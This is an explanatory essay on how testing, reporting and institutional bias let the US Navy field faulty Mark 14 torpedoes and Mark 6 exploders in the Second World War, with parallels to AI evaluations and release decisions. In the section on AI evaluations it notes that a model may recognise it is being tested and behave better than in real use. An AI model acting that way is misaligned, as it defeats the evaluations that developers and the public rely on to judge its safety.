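# Why organisations field systems their own tests show are unreliable

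## What does it mean to field a system that failed its own tests?

Fielding a system means putting it into real use, for example by issuing a weapon to military units or releasing an AI model to users. Organisations normally test a system first, but sometimes they field it even though their own tests show it is unreliable, or keep it in service after its users report failures. Weapons programmes are a good place to study this because patrol reports and official histories describe wartime failures. Many such records exist for the American and German torpedoes of the Second World War. AI developers face a similar choice when a new model does badly in testing.

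On 24 December 1941, Tyrrell Jacobs, captain of the US submarine *Sargo*, fired 12 torpedoes at four ships. He fired the last four from what *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) describes as a textbook position, but none of the 12 hit. Jacobs concluded that the torpedoes were passing underneath the ships, and he radioed his doubts about the weapon, the Mark 14. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, whose station at Newport, Rhode Island, had designed and built the Mark 14, at first blamed the submarine captains. It sent a torpedo expert to investigate. According to an officer's account quoted in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011), the expert could not point to a single fault in the crews' procedures, but his report put all the blame on them. The Mark 14 did run about ten feet too deep, as the Bureau acknowledged in August 1942.

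### Four situations

It is tempting to say that the Navy sent its submarines to war with a torpedo it knew to be bad. That is too simple. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official wartime history, puts the Bureau's resistance down to "misplaced confidence in its own past work" and denies any wish to cover up errors. The Bureau is hardly a neutral judge of its own motives, but the same chapter is candid about what went wrong, and it contains examples of four situations that people often run together:

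- Nobody tested the system realistically. In May 1926 a torpedo with the new magnetic exploder, a device meant to set off the warhead beneath a ship, sank an old submarine. The Navy made no further destructive test of the exploder before the war.
- The developer tested the system with an instrument that could not show the fault. Newport's depth recorder sensed water pressure at a badly chosen point on the torpedo, and so it erred in the same direction as the torpedo's own depth control.
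- A test showed the fault, and the people who held the result discounted it. Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets to see how deep they ran, and when the nets disagreed with the recorder, its staff went with the recorder.
- The organisation knew about the fault, told the users and accepted it. In January 1942 the Bureau informed the fleet that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran four feet deeper than its setting. Submariners set it shallower.

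Discounting a result means giving it less weight in a decision than the evidence warrants, whether by disputing it, explaining it away, withholding it or ignoring it. Of the four examples, only the net firings fit that definition, and even that is arguable. The nets did not hang straight in a current, so Newport's staff had some reason to prefer their recorder. But the net was an independent reference, meaning that it did not share the possible errors of the torpedo or the recorder. Repeated firings would have averaged out much of the scatter in the net readings, but they could not have removed an error that the recorder and the torpedo shared.

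The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More money and live targets would have helped with the magnetic exploder, and a better instrument would have helped with the depth recorder. Neither helps much when people already have a sound result and set it aside. A fault that everyone knows about may need no urgent remedy. The Mark 10 notice caused no trouble because captains could correct for a predictable error. The same weapon can move from one situation to another. The Mark 10 had entered service in 1915, so crews had relied on it for more than 25 years before anyone told them how deep it ran.

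### From test to warning

A bad test result protects nobody until it reaches someone who can act on it. Someone has to run the test, record what happened and report it to the people responsible, who then have to decide what to do and warn the users. Any of these steps can fail.

Problems with testing, records and reporting can each hide a system's faults. Between the wars, the US fleet held regular torpedo exercises, but crews set practice shots to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either ship or torpedo, and nobody measured how far below the ship they passed. Every torpedo came with a log of its trial runs, but these logs repeated the recorder's error. According to Matthews, wartime secrecy restricted patrol reports to officers with a need to know, so few people in the Navy could see how serious the torpedo trouble was.

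In 1939 a test result reached the people making the decision. Newport reported to the Bureau that the magnetic exploder was firing early for reasons it could not explain. The Bureau arranged for a physicist to visit, and within about a week he found four causes. He also told the Bureau that Newport's engineers were not using proper tests. The Bureau's chief ordered corrections, but they proved inadequate.

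Warnings that the Mark 14 torpedo ran too deep took months to reach the submarine forces. According to a Naval Submarine League history of American torpedoes, Newport concluded from its tests of October 1941 that the torpedo ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands at the time. The Bureau's chief wrote to the Pacific submarine commander on 30 March 1942, and a circular to the submarine forces followed on 29 April, almost five months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Repeat tests in February and March accounted for part of the delay, and again gave four feet, still well short of the true figure. Waiting for confirmation is a defensible reason for delay, but the Bureau had announced an error of the same size in the Mark 10 on 5 January, so it was able and willing to send such warnings.

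Small losses at each link compound. If each of the five links independently passed on nine out of ten bad results, users would hear about roughly six in ten, since 0.9 to the fifth power is 0.59.

Field evidence, meaning reports of failure from the people who use the system, enters the chain partway along. Nobody controlled the conditions in which the failure happened, so whoever receives the report can always suggest another cause. When a well-aimed torpedo missed, the Bureau could blame one erratic run or poor aim. That was a reasonable guess for a single miss, but it became a poor one as the misses accumulated.

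### Developer tests, operational tests and test owners

In a developer test, the body that builds a system tries it out or has someone else do so, usually under controlled conditions. The main purpose is to find faults while the design can still change, and to check that each unit meets its specification. In an operational test, ordinary users try the system under conditions close to real use. Title 10 of the US Code defines this for American weapons as a field test "under realistic combat conditions", with equipment meant for "typical military users". A glossary from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the purpose of operational testing as finding out when and where the system will work.

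The Mark 14 torpedo had undergone extensive developer testing but hardly any operational testing before it was used in war. Newport fired its torpedoes on its own range before issuing them, but such firings can differ from a war shot in ways that affect depth. According to the Naval Submarine League, testers may launch from a barge instead of a submerged tube, at a different speed, or with a test head lighter than the real warhead. Cost was a major reason for the lack of operational testing. A torpedo cost around $10,000, about as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, and the Navy's entire budget averaged under $350 million a year from 1923 to 1934. According to Cox, the US Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war, whereas the Japanese navy fired many live torpedoes at target ships and had reliable torpedoes.

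Developers and outsiders can each test realistically or badly. Matthews thinks that adequate developer testing should have caught all three of the Mark 14's main faults before full production, and that Newport could have afforded it by testing stand-ins and separate components rather than whole torpedoes. He also thinks that a legal requirement for independent operational testing would have kept the torpedo out of the war until the Navy had fixed it. This second claim is less certain, because the Navy had so few torpedoes.

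The test owner is the body that chooses the tests, holds the results and controls who sees them. For American torpedoes, this was the Bureau, acting through Newport, which had a monopoly on developing and producing them from 1923. The station that designed the depth control therefore also supplied the recorder that checked it and the logs that captains relied on. The US military later separated development from testing, at least for operational tests. According to the National Academies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the armed services in 1971 to assign such tests to commands independent of the developers.

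### How a torpedo of the 1930s worked

A torpedo is a small unmanned vessel with an explosive charge in its nose. The Mark 14 was about 20 feet long and 21 inches across. It could travel 4,500 yards at 46 knots, or twice as far at about 31. *Torpedoes* (1957), a chapter of the US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, describes the machinery of the closely related Mark 15, which destroyers carried. Alcohol burned with compressed air in a combustion chamber, and a spray of water kept the chamber from overheating. The water turned to steam, and the steam and hot gas drove two turbines, which turned two propellers in opposite directions. A gyroscope held the torpedo on course.

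The torpedo's depth control relied on water pressure, which rises by about one atmosphere for every 33 feet of sea water. One side of a flexible diaphragm was open to the sea, and a spring pushed back from the other side. If the torpedo sank below its set depth, the extra pressure moved the diaphragm, and a small air-powered engine tilted the horizontal rudders to bring the torpedo up. A pendulum sensed the torpedo's slope and eased the rudders back as it climbed, so that it levelled off without overshooting. The mechanism used the pressure at one point on the torpedo as its measure of depth, but water flowing past a fast-moving body changes the pressure on its skin, which is one source of the Mark 14's depth error.

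For practice and trial shots, crews replaced the warhead with an exercise head full of liquid. At the end of the run, compressed air blew the liquid out and the torpedo floated to the surface, where a boat could collect it.

The exploder is the device that sets off a torpedo's warhead; the British and German navies called it a pistol. It had to be safe near the firing submarine and certain to work at the target. In the American Mark 6, water rushing past the torpedo spun a small turbine, which moved the detonator into position over the first 450 yards. The contact exploder fired when the shock of impact displaced a weight, which released a spring-driven firing pin. The pin struck a cap that fired the detonator, the detonator set off a booster charge, and the booster set off the main charge of several hundred pounds of high explosive.

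The Mark 6 also had a magnetic trigger, meant to fire the warhead under the keel without the torpedo touching the ship. A steel hull distorts the earth's magnetic field around it. As the torpedo passed into the distorted field, the change produced a small voltage in a coil, which the exploder amplified to release the firing pin. An explosion under the keel was attractive because large warships had armour and extra outer compartments along their sides but little protection underneath. Matthews adds that the surrounding water confines an explosion in every direction except upwards, so a charge beneath the keel can break a ship's back.

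The torpedo's parts depended on one another. A torpedo that ran too deep might pass too far below the target to set off its magnetic trigger, so the captain couldn't learn whether the trigger worked. Through a periscope, bad aim, deep running and a failed exploder all looked much alike, because in each case the target sailed on. A warhead that went off too early could even look like a hit.

### AI evaluations and release decisions

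An AI evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities, reliability or behaviour. Testers give the model a set of tasks, record what it does and score the results. A program can score some tasks, for instance by running code the model has written, while a person or a second model grades others. An evaluation of abilities might measure how well the model can break into a computer system. A reliability evaluation might repeat the same question many times and count the wrong answers. Evaluations of behaviour test what the model tends to do, such as whether it tells a user that it failed to finish a job.

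Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model to the public or for use inside the company. They often set thresholds in advance that require certain safeguards before release if a model has a certain dangerous ability. If a result is bad, managers can order more training, add safeguards, restrict access, or postpone or cancel the release. They can also release the model and publish the flaw, as the Bureau did with the Mark 10, or decide that the evaluation was at fault. With each major model, many developers publish a document, usually called a system card, that summarises the evaluations. It serves as the warning to users, and the developer, as test owner, usually decides what goes into it.

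Testing a model does not destroy it, so AI developers lack the US Navy's excuse that each live test would use up an expensive weapon. Realistic tests are still hard to achieve, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Every evaluation it recognises will then err in the same direction, much as Newport's recorder erred along with the torpedo. Tests can also be too small to catch rare failures. A model that misbehaves in one of every thousand conversations has about an 82% chance of completing a 200-conversation test without a failure (0.999 to the power of 200), but it would misbehave about a thousand times in a million conversations with the public.

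## How did the US Navy's depth tests hide a ten-foot error?

A Mark 14 torpedo set to run at 10 feet ran at about 20. Too much weight in the nose caused part of the error, and a badly placed pressure sensor caused the rest. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport test-fired its torpedoes before issuing them, but the firings didn't reveal either fault because the practice torpedoes were lighter than the real ones and the depth recorder made almost the same error as the depth control.

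### The heavier warhead

A loaded torpedo weighs more than the water it displaces, so it sinks unless it moves forward and its rudders hold it up. The depth control raises the rudders when it senses too much pressure. A torpedo with a heavier nose therefore settles somewhat deeper, where the extra pressure is enough to keep the rudders raised.

For years the exercise head closely matched the warhead it replaced, according to *Torpedoes*, the Bureau of Ordnance's official history. They stopped matching when the Bureau enlarged the charge in steps, from 507 pounds of TNT to 668 pounds of Torpex, a stronger explosive. Newport sometimes fired torpedoes with dummy-loaded warheads, but too rarely to reveal the problem. Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* gives the charge as 507 pounds when the war began, so some of the increase may have come too late to explain the first misses. But the article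 also says that even then, a torpedo with a head full of TNT weighed significantly more than one with a head full of water.

### The flow of water past the hull

Pressure is a reliable measure of depth only in still water. At the tip of a moving torpedo's nose, the water comes to rest against the hull and its pressure rises above the normal pressure for that depth. Expressed as an equivalent depth of water, the rise is

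h = v² / 2g

where v is the torpedo's speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 32.2 feet per second squared. The Mark 14's high speed of 46 knots is 77.6 feet per second, which makes h about 94 feet. At its low speed of 31.5 knots, h is about 44 feet. The Naval Submarine League history gives 39 feet for 30 knots and 88 feet for 45 knots, about 2% below what the formula yields.

The water speeds up behind the nose as it flows around the hull. Wherever it moves past the hull faster than the torpedo is travelling, the pressure falls below normal. The pressure drops steeply just behind the nose, recovers to slightly below normal along the straight middle, and drops again around the tapering tail.

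The Mark 14's depth control measured pressure in the tail section. Earlier torpedoes had carried the mechanism well forward, but when the Bureau adopted a new type, the Uhlan gear, it moved the mechanism aft, where there was more room and the rudders were close by. Older torpedoes could run most of their range before recovering from their initial dive, whereas the Uhlan gear brought a torpedo back to depth almost at once. But low pressure at the tail had the same effect on the gear as shallow water, so the gear steered the torpedo down until the pressure matched the setting.

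At 46 knots, water flowing past the sensor only 5% faster than the torpedo is travelling lowers the pressure there by the equivalent of ten feet of depth.

The error from flow grows with the square of the speed. If flow had caused all ten feet of error at 46 knots, that would be a little under 11% of the 94 feet, and the same share of 44 feet gives 4.7 feet at the low speed. This is a simplification, because weight caused part of the error. That part would not have shrunk at low speed and would probably have grown, since a slower torpedo gets less lift from the water.

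In *Torpedoes Through the Thirties*, the first part of the Naval Submarine League's history, Milford thinks that the designers overlooked the effect of higher speed, which he estimates roughly doubled a flow error already present in the Mark 10. Going from the Mark 10's 36 knots to 46 would multiply the error by only about 1.6, but a sensor position that was tolerable on a slow torpedo could still be a serious fault on a fast one. The necessary theory was readily available in the 1930s, though the League's history suggests that most design engineers did not know it.

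### An accurate recorder in the wrong place

*The Reasons for Failure of our World War II Naval Torpedoes* (Vose, 2004) describes how the Newport torpedo station measured depth. Vose, a naval officer, had lived at the station as a teenager, when his father was its production officer. Staff fired each torpedo from a barge in Narragansett Bay with a recorder in its exercise head. Inside the recorder, clockwork pulled a paper tape under two markers. Water pressure moved one to show depth, and a pendulum moved the other to show roll. An English firm made the recorders, and Vose remembered each having its own calibrated scale. Staff checked the recorders before and after every run.

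Vose has no doubt that the recorders were accurate, but they sat immediately behind the curve of the nose, in a region of low pressure. The depth control was near the back of the torpedo, where the flow lowered the pressure by almost the same amount.

Suppose a torpedo set to run at 10 feet is running at 20 because of the flow. The pressure at its depth control is what still water would exert at 10 feet, so the control keeps the torpedo at 20. The pressure at the recorder is about the same, so the tape shows 10 feet. Newport's staff then record the run as accurate in the torpedo's log.

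More careful calibration could not have solved this, because the recorder read correctly in still water or a pressure tank and went wrong only when water was flowing past it. Each successful check gave the staff another reason to trust the instrument. More test runs would not have helped either, since the recorder and the depth control would still have agreed. A recorder at the tip of the nose would have been less dangerous, because it would have shown depths of around 100 feet and somebody would have had to investigate.

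Newport occasionally fired torpedoes through nets, a test that did not rely on pressure, but its staff discounted the results when they contradicted the recorder. A current that pushes a net sideways also lifts it, so a hole 20 feet down the net is at a shallower depth. But for a torpedo running at 10 feet to make that hole, the current would have to hold the net 60 degrees from the vertical. Such a large tilt should have been obvious, and the staff could have measured it or waited for slack water.

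### What the Navy did to save torpedoes

A torpedo cost around $10,000, and that price affected almost every test. According to NUSC, the Navy's underwater research centre, Newport received only about $30,000 a year for torpedo research and development in the 1920s, roughly the price of three torpedoes. Vose, who remembers the Navy cutting his father's pay by 15% during the Depression, thinks a proposal to use up several torpedoes in tests would have caused "massive heart failures" in Washington.

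To save money, Newport wanted every practice torpedo back, which discouraged shots with heavy dummy warheads because those torpedoes would sink. For the same reason, the fleet usually set practice shots to pass under the target. Cox describes exercise torpedoes that carried an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. The Navy counted a test as a success if the torpedo passed beneath the ship, so one running ten feet too deep succeeded as easily as an accurate one. The only depth error that could have caused a failure was running too shallow.

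The need to save money explains the lack of live shots better than the neglect of nets, because an exercise torpedo can go through a net and still float up for recovery at the end of its run. *Torpedoes* calls net firings arduous and costly, but a few a year, with heads of the right weight, would have cost little compared with a stock of torpedoes that ran too deep. Vose believes that nets would have revealed the fault long before the war. The Naval Submarine League history is sympathetic about the Navy's budget but finds no excuse for failing to check the recorder against an absolute standard.

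### A station without rivals

The Navy gave Newport its monopoly partly to save money. In the early 1920s it stopped using E. W. Bliss, a private company that had designed and built many of its earlier torpedoes. NUSC cites patent disputes and confidence in Newport's 15 years of manufacturing experience, but cost seems to have been the main motive. The Navy also halted torpedo manufacture at its Washington and Alexandria plants. According to Milford, from 1 July 1923 until 1940 no naval establishment or company other than Newport designed or produced a new torpedo for the Navy, or parts for one.

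Newport built only a few hundred torpedoes of its first two wholly independent designs, the Marks 11 and 12, so it had little experience of how its work performed in service. The Mark 14 and its sister torpedoes for aircraft and destroyers were the first all-Newport designs that the Navy used heavily. Newport had no competing design team to question where it had put a pressure sensor. Vose compares the low pressure around the recorder to the low pressure above an aircraft's wing. An outside aircraft engineer might have noticed the problem.

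Secrecy and New England politicians' interest in local jobs both helped to keep outsiders away from Newport, but other secret Navy projects did involve outsiders. The Naval Submarine League history contrasts Newport with the Naval Research Laboratory, which told the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories all about its radar work in 1937 and brought in the Radio Corporation of America the next year. The Bureau of Ordnance enlisted three companies to help develop its gun-aiming equipment under comparable secrecy. Newport also had warnings from abroad, in well-documented reports that German and British torpedoes had run deep in the First World War.

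### Mud off Coronado

In 1938 a group of destroyers held battle practice off Coronado, California, and about half of their torpedoes malfunctioned. Many surfaced with mud on their exercise heads, although the water was 90 feet deep. The destroyer command concluded that the torpedoes had run much too deep. After a heated exchange of letters, the Bureau sent a torpedo officer to investigate. According to *Torpedoes*, he was more impressed by signs of poor maintenance and rough handling than by the mud.

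A steady ten-foot error could not have taken a torpedo from its usual running depth down to 90 feet, so something else must have gone wrong, and his explanation, bad maintenance, was plausible. But the sea floor was an independent reference, and it showed that torpedoes could run far deeper than intended. The Bureau could have tested the maintenance explanation by firing a few torpedoes prepared by Newport through a net. Instead, it kept trusting Newport's procedures for three more years.

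### Why Newport found only four feet

Newport's tests in October 1941 showed a depth error of four feet, but submarine commands did not hear about them. After complaints from the fleet, Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered Newport to repeat the tests. The repeat tests, in February and March 1942, also showed an error of four feet. Blandy's correspondence with the Pacific submarine commander indicates that the Bureau and Newport blamed the error on practice heads that were lighter than warheads.

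That explanation was correct but incomplete, and it may account for the figure. If Newport put heavier heads on its torpedoes but still measured their depth with the pressure recorder, it would have found the error due to weight and missed the error due to flow. Four feet from weight and about six from flow would add up to the ten that the Bureau later admitted. This is only a likely reconstruction, because the surviving accounts do not say how Newport measured depth in these tests. If it is right, repeating the test did not help, because the second result contained the same error as the first. A captain who followed the Bureau's warnings of 30 March and 29 April and set his torpedoes four feet shallower would still have been firing them about six feet too deep.

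### The net at Frenchman Bay

Charles Lockwood took command of the submarines of the Southwest Pacific in May 1942 and found many reports of well-aimed torpedoes passing under their targets. One came from James Coe, captain of the *Skipjack*, who complained that a round trip of 8,500 miles into enemy waters was "an undesirable manner of gaining information" that a torpedo station could discover any morning. The Naval Historical Society of Australia's *Local Australian/USA Submarine Initiative Helps Turn the Tide of War Against Japan* (2017) quotes the complaint and describes Lockwood's response.

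Lockwood's staff hung a fishing net across Frenchman Bay, at Albany in Western Australia. In tests that began on 20 June, Coe's submarine fired three torpedoes at it, with practice heads that the crew had prepared to weigh as much as live ones. Invention & Technology gives the results:

| Depth setting | Depth of hole in net | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 feet | 25 feet | 15 feet |
| 10 feet | 18 feet | 8 feet |
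| 0 feet | 11 feet | 11 feet |

The average error was just over 11 feet. Three shots that varied this much cannot establish the exact size of the error, but even the smallest error was twice what Newport had found.

The Bureau rejected the results. According to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, by a former commander of the US submarine force, it objected to the test torpedoes' trim, the balance of weight between nose and tail. Two torpedoes of the same weight can have different trim, so the crew's care over weight did not fully answer the objection. The Bureau had also just blamed a four-foot error on weight in the head, and it could reasonably ask whether a badly prepared head had caused a larger one. It was less reasonable to leave the matter there, because submarines based at Pearl Harbor had reported the same behaviour and the Bureau could have run a properly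 balanced test of its own within days. Instead, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, it suggested that Lockwood conserve his torpedoes.

Lockwood modified the exercise heads to meet the objection and repeated the test on 18 July. Another submarine, the *Saury*, fired five torpedoes at the net, and all five ran deep. Cox notes that by the time of Lockwood's first tests, the Pacific submarines had already fired more than 800 torpedoes in the war, about a year's production, with little success.

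### Who forced the retest?

According to *Torpedoes*, the Bureau's own account, Admiral Ernest King, commander in chief of the US fleet, responded to his captains' complaints by ordering net firings in the summer of 1942. These showed that the Mark 14 ran an average of ten feet too deep when fired from submerged tubes, and the Navy's forces received official notice of the error on 1 August. *Torpedoes* does not mention Lockwood, Frenchman Bay or the Bureau's objections in its passage on the depth error.

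Milford, who also wrote the relevant part of the Naval Submarine League history, describes a much less orderly process, in which the submariners measured the error themselves "in a mood of desperation", the Bureau and Newport criticised their methods, and only King's intervention made them investigate again and accept the ten-foot figure. Invention & Technology also reports that King ordered the Bureau's test after Lockwood's, and the Council of American Ambassadors article mentions a letter in which King directed the Bureau to correct the fault.

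In all these versions, King forced the issue and the Bureau did not retest on its own initiative. They may be compatible, since the firings in the Bureau's account could be the retest that followed Frenchman Bay. But leaving out Lockwood's tests makes it look as if the Navy answered its captains' complaints with a test, when the Bureau had a good measurement from its users in June and disputed it until King stepped in.

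Milford's sequence is more convincing because other accounts supply dates, submarines and individual depth readings that fit it. Those accounts are not entirely independent, though. The former submarine commander took his story from an earlier history of the submarine war, and Milford warns that submariners tended to exaggerate their part in solving the torpedo's problems. The physical evidence is less open to that suspicion, because the *Skipjack*'s surface firings in Australia and the later tests from submerged tubes gave nearly the same error.

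The notice of 1 August came six weeks after the first shots at Frenchman Bay and nearly eight months after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Captains could now compensate by setting their torpedoes ten feet shallower. If flow caused most of the error, this correction was too large at low speed, but captains seldom used the low speed. According to Cox, many simply set the depth to zero, which made a torpedo more likely to break the surface.

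The Bureau still had to find out why the torpedo ran deep. It eventually remedied the problem by measuring the pressure inside the torpedo's middle section, which filled with sea water at close to the pressure of still water at the same depth. It distributed conversion kits late in 1942, although the Naval Submarine League history also dates the change in the torpedoes to the second half of 1943. Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, more of them reached their targets, and captains began to see that many exploded too early or not at all.

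## Why were the American exploder faults denied until 1943?

The Mark 6 exploder had two serious faults. Its magnetic trigger often fired too early or not at all, and its contact mechanism tended to jam when a fast torpedo struck a ship squarely. Submariners suspected the exploder from the first weeks of the war, but the Navy kept using the magnetic trigger until mid-1943 and did not repair the contact mechanism until that autumn. The Bureau of Ordnance had kept the device so secret that nobody had used it much in service. Once the war began, the fleet's reports gave the Bureau reasons both to trust the exploder and to doubt it.

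### How the magnetic trigger worked

Frank Blazich of the National Museum of American History, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how the exploder worked. Its sensor was a coil of wire around a 34-inch rod of permalloy, an alloy that concentrates magnetic fields. The coil produced a higher voltage the faster the field through it changed. Near a steel hull, the voltage rose enough to trigger a thyratron, a gas-filled tube that acted as a switch. The thyratron sent current to an electromagnet, which moved a chain of small levers that displaced a ring and released the spring-driven firing pins.

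The magnetic trigger set off the contact mechanism by displacing the same ring that a collision would. The Naval Submarine League history attributes this roundabout design to secrecy. The design allowed the Bureau to issue the Mark 5, which lacked the magnetic parts but otherwise looked and worked the same.

The coil responded to the horizontal part of the magnetic field, so the exploder behaved differently in different parts of the world. The earth's field is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. At Newport it slopes at about 60 degrees, according to the League's history. A steep field magnetises a hull mainly up and down, while a flat one magnetises it sideways or lengthwise.

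A simplified model, which treats the hull as one small magnet with the torpedo passing straight beneath it, shows why this matters. If the magnet is vertical, the horizontal field changes fastest directly under the keel, which is where the warhead should explode. If the magnet is horizontal and points along the torpedo's path, the rate of change is zero directly under the keel and peaks on either side. For a magnet of equal strength, those peaks are only about two-thirds as high. An exploder tuned for the vertical case could therefore fire in the wrong place or not fire at all. Real ships are long and have some permanent magnetism of their own, so the pattern at sea was more complicated.

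American submarines fought much of their war near the magnetic equator, which crosses the southern Philippines. *Torpedoes*, the Bureau's official history, reports that most of the exploder's tests took place in a single magnetic latitude. Matthews describes one exception, a secret test at the equator in the early 1930s to measure the magnetic field of the cruiser *Indianapolis*. Someone evidently suspected that latitude mattered, though Matthews thinks the Bureau did not grasp how much the field varied.

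### Two shots at a submarine

The Bureau began the project in June 1922 and had an exploder ready for a live test four years later. Blazich writes that on 26 May 1926 the Newport station fired two torpedoes at the *L-8*, an obsolete submarine. The first passed underneath without exploding, and the second broke the submarine in two.

*Torpedoes* mentions only one shot, a success, and dates it to 8 May. Two shots are much more likely, because Matthews also counts two, one of them a failure, and the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes an official photograph of a torpedo's bubbles crossing under the intact hulk. A caption in the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test* (2006) agrees with Blazich that the date was 26 May. The "8" in the official history may be a slip caused by the submarine's name, but that is a guess.

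Leaving out the failed shot makes the test look like proof that the idea worked, when one success in two attempts should have led to more firings. Even with both shots counted, little can be learned about reliability from the test, because the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 99%.

The Navy never again fired a live torpedo with a magnetic exploder at a target in peacetime. Shortage of money is a weaker excuse here than for the depth tests, because *Torpedoes* concedes that budget cuts affected the exploder less than other underwater weapons. The Navy continued other kinds of test, but exercise torpedoes with a camera in place of the magnetic sensor could not show whether the exploder would have fired.

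### A device the fleet had never seen

The Bureau feared that if other navies learned of the exploder, they would develop countermeasures or redesign their hulls. A small group at Newport assembled and tested it in seclusion, and even the people working on it had only a vague idea of its purpose. The fleet received the Mark 5 and did not know that the Mark 6 existed. The secrecy protected very little, since Britain, Germany and Italy developed their own magnetic exploders before the war.

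The secrecy also wasted a chance to test the magnetic exploder during ordinary exercises. Practice shots under the target ship were a poor way to check depth, but they would have been a good way to test this device. If practice torpedoes had carried it with something harmless in place of the explosive, exercises could have tested it hundreds of times, in many waters and against many kinds of ship.

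In 1939 the physicist who visited Newport clearly warned the Bureau that he had found four causes of premature explosions and that the station's tests were improper. His criticism of the tests was more important, because improper tests could have missed other faults too. Admiral Furlong, then the Bureau's chief, ordered corrections, but the Navy still did not try the exploder against a real target. *Torpedoes* does not list the four causes, so it is hard to tell whether the wartime failures had the same causes.

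Admiral William Blandy, who succeeded Furlong, relaxed the secrecy in 1941. That summer, a few months before the United States entered the war, Newport began to train selected officers, and the Bureau issued a limited number of Mark 6 exploders to the fleet. At first, only captains and torpedo officers were allowed to know how the exploder worked, according to the Council of American Ambassadors article, but it soon became clear that the men who maintained it needed to know too.

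By then the Navy may no longer have needed the magnetic trigger. Matthews points out that it was meant to sink battleships. When battle fleets became too fast for submarines to accompany, the submarines' main job became sinking merchant ships, which a plain contact exploder could have done. But torpedoes were scarce. The shortage had already discouraged testing, and it now led the Navy to tell captains to rely on the untested magnetic trigger so that they would need only one torpedo per target.

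### Ten percent or two percent?

In December 1941 Tyrrell Jacobs, the captain of the *Sargo*, had his crew disable the magnetic triggers on their torpedoes. According to the Naval Submarine League history, this got him into considerable trouble. The Bureau still believed in the trigger, and early in 1942 it suggested setting torpedoes to run ten feet beneath the target's keel. Because the Mark 14 ran ten feet too deep, it would have passed about 20 feet below the keel, where the trigger might not respond and an explosion would do little damage.

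The two faults could also cancel each other out. Some torpedoes aimed at a ship's side ran underneath it instead, where the magnetic trigger fired them. The captain saw an explosion, had no sign that anything was wrong, and reported a hit.

In August 1942 captains began to correct for the depth error, and premature explosions became much more noticeable. A torpedo set shallower than the target's draft approached the hull from the side and could enter the target's magnetic field early enough to explode about 50 feet short. According to the Council of American Ambassadors article, torpedoes running closer to the surface were also more exposed to waves, which could jolt the delicate mechanism into firing.

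Submariners believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded prematurely. The Bureau, which analysed combat reports as they came in, put the figure at no more than 2%. According to the Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942. The submariners' estimate would mean about 144 premature explosions that year, and the Bureau's would mean fewer than 30.

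*Torpedoes* says that nobody could determine the true figure for premature explosions, but the Bureau's method probably produced too low a number. An explosion 50 feet short of a ship threw up a column of water that hid the ship from the periscope, so it looked like a perfect hit. If the captain reported a hit, the Bureau could not tell that the explosion had been premature. The submariners' figure could also have been too high, because a captain who had missed had a motive to blame the torpedo.

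Captains overestimated their success. According to the Defense Media Network article, the Navy credited them with sinking 211 ships in 1942, but Japanese records examined after the war supported only 109. Premature explosions can explain only part of that gap, because captains made other mistakes.

Some captains made the evidence less reliable. Cox writes that nearly all those who suspected the exploder asked permission to disable its magnetic trigger, and their superiors refused. Some disabled it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. A disabled trigger could not set off a torpedo too early, so if the Bureau counted these shots with the others, they lowered the recorded rate of premature explosions and made the trigger look better than it was.

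The Bureau first blamed badly adjusted brushes in the exploder's generator and, before the end of 1942, told Newport to redesign the device to run on batteries. It suggested arming the torpedo after 700 yards instead of 450, but the Pacific commanders did not accept this. Later it issued a formula for using the exploder that took account of magnetic latitude, the target's course, width and draft, and any treatment to reduce its magnetism. A captain at the periscope could hardly have known all of these. Admirals Ernest King and Charles Lockwood supported a recommendation for a simple exploder instead.

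The fleet was divided over the Bureau. Robert English, who commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor in 1942, took the Bureau's side and blamed his captains' lack of initiative, according to a documentary that Matthews quotes. Lockwood, who took over in early 1943, was more willing to challenge the Bureau. On a visit to Washington, he told a conference of submarine officers that if the Bureau could not supply torpedoes that exploded, somebody should design a boat hook to rip the plates off enemy ships. Blandy, an old friend, accused him of trying to discredit the Bureau.

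On 9 April 1943 the *Tunny* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. According to Cox, seven would have hit if they had not exploded early, and the attack only lightly damaged one carrier. Lockwood also had decoded Japanese radio messages that reported premature explosions. These were much better evidence than a captain's view through a periscope, because the crew of the target ship can tell whether a torpedo has exploded short of the hull. Lockwood took the messages and his captains' reports to Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, who promptly agreed to disable the triggers.

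The sources disagree about the date of Nimitz's order to disable the magnetic triggers. *Torpedoes* and NavSource's *Tinosa (SS-283)*, a page on an enthusiasts' website, give 24 July 1943. Cox, Blazich and both Naval Submarine League articles give 24 June, which is more likely. The submarine *Tinosa* had been at sea since 7 July when it attacked a tanker on 24 July, and NavSource reports that its captain checked during the attack that his magnetic triggers were disabled. He might have disabled them without permission, as others did, so this does not prove that the order came in June.

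### Why Christie kept the trigger

Nimitz's order did not cover Rear Admiral Ralph Christie's submarines in the Southwest Pacific, which came under a different command. Matthews writes that Christie had led the secret exploder project at Newport as a lieutenant and now ordered his crews not to tamper with the device.

*Torpedoes* gives a more respectable motive than pride for keeping the exploder in use. Christie was not satisfied with it, but he feared that if his command abandoned it too, nobody would have any reason to develop it further. He hoped that careful maintenance would give acceptable results in the meantime. The magnetic trigger also had some successes. American submarines sank about 1.4 million tons of Japanese merchant shipping between December 1941 and August 1943, and the Naval Submarine League history credits the trigger with some of this, perhaps a large part.

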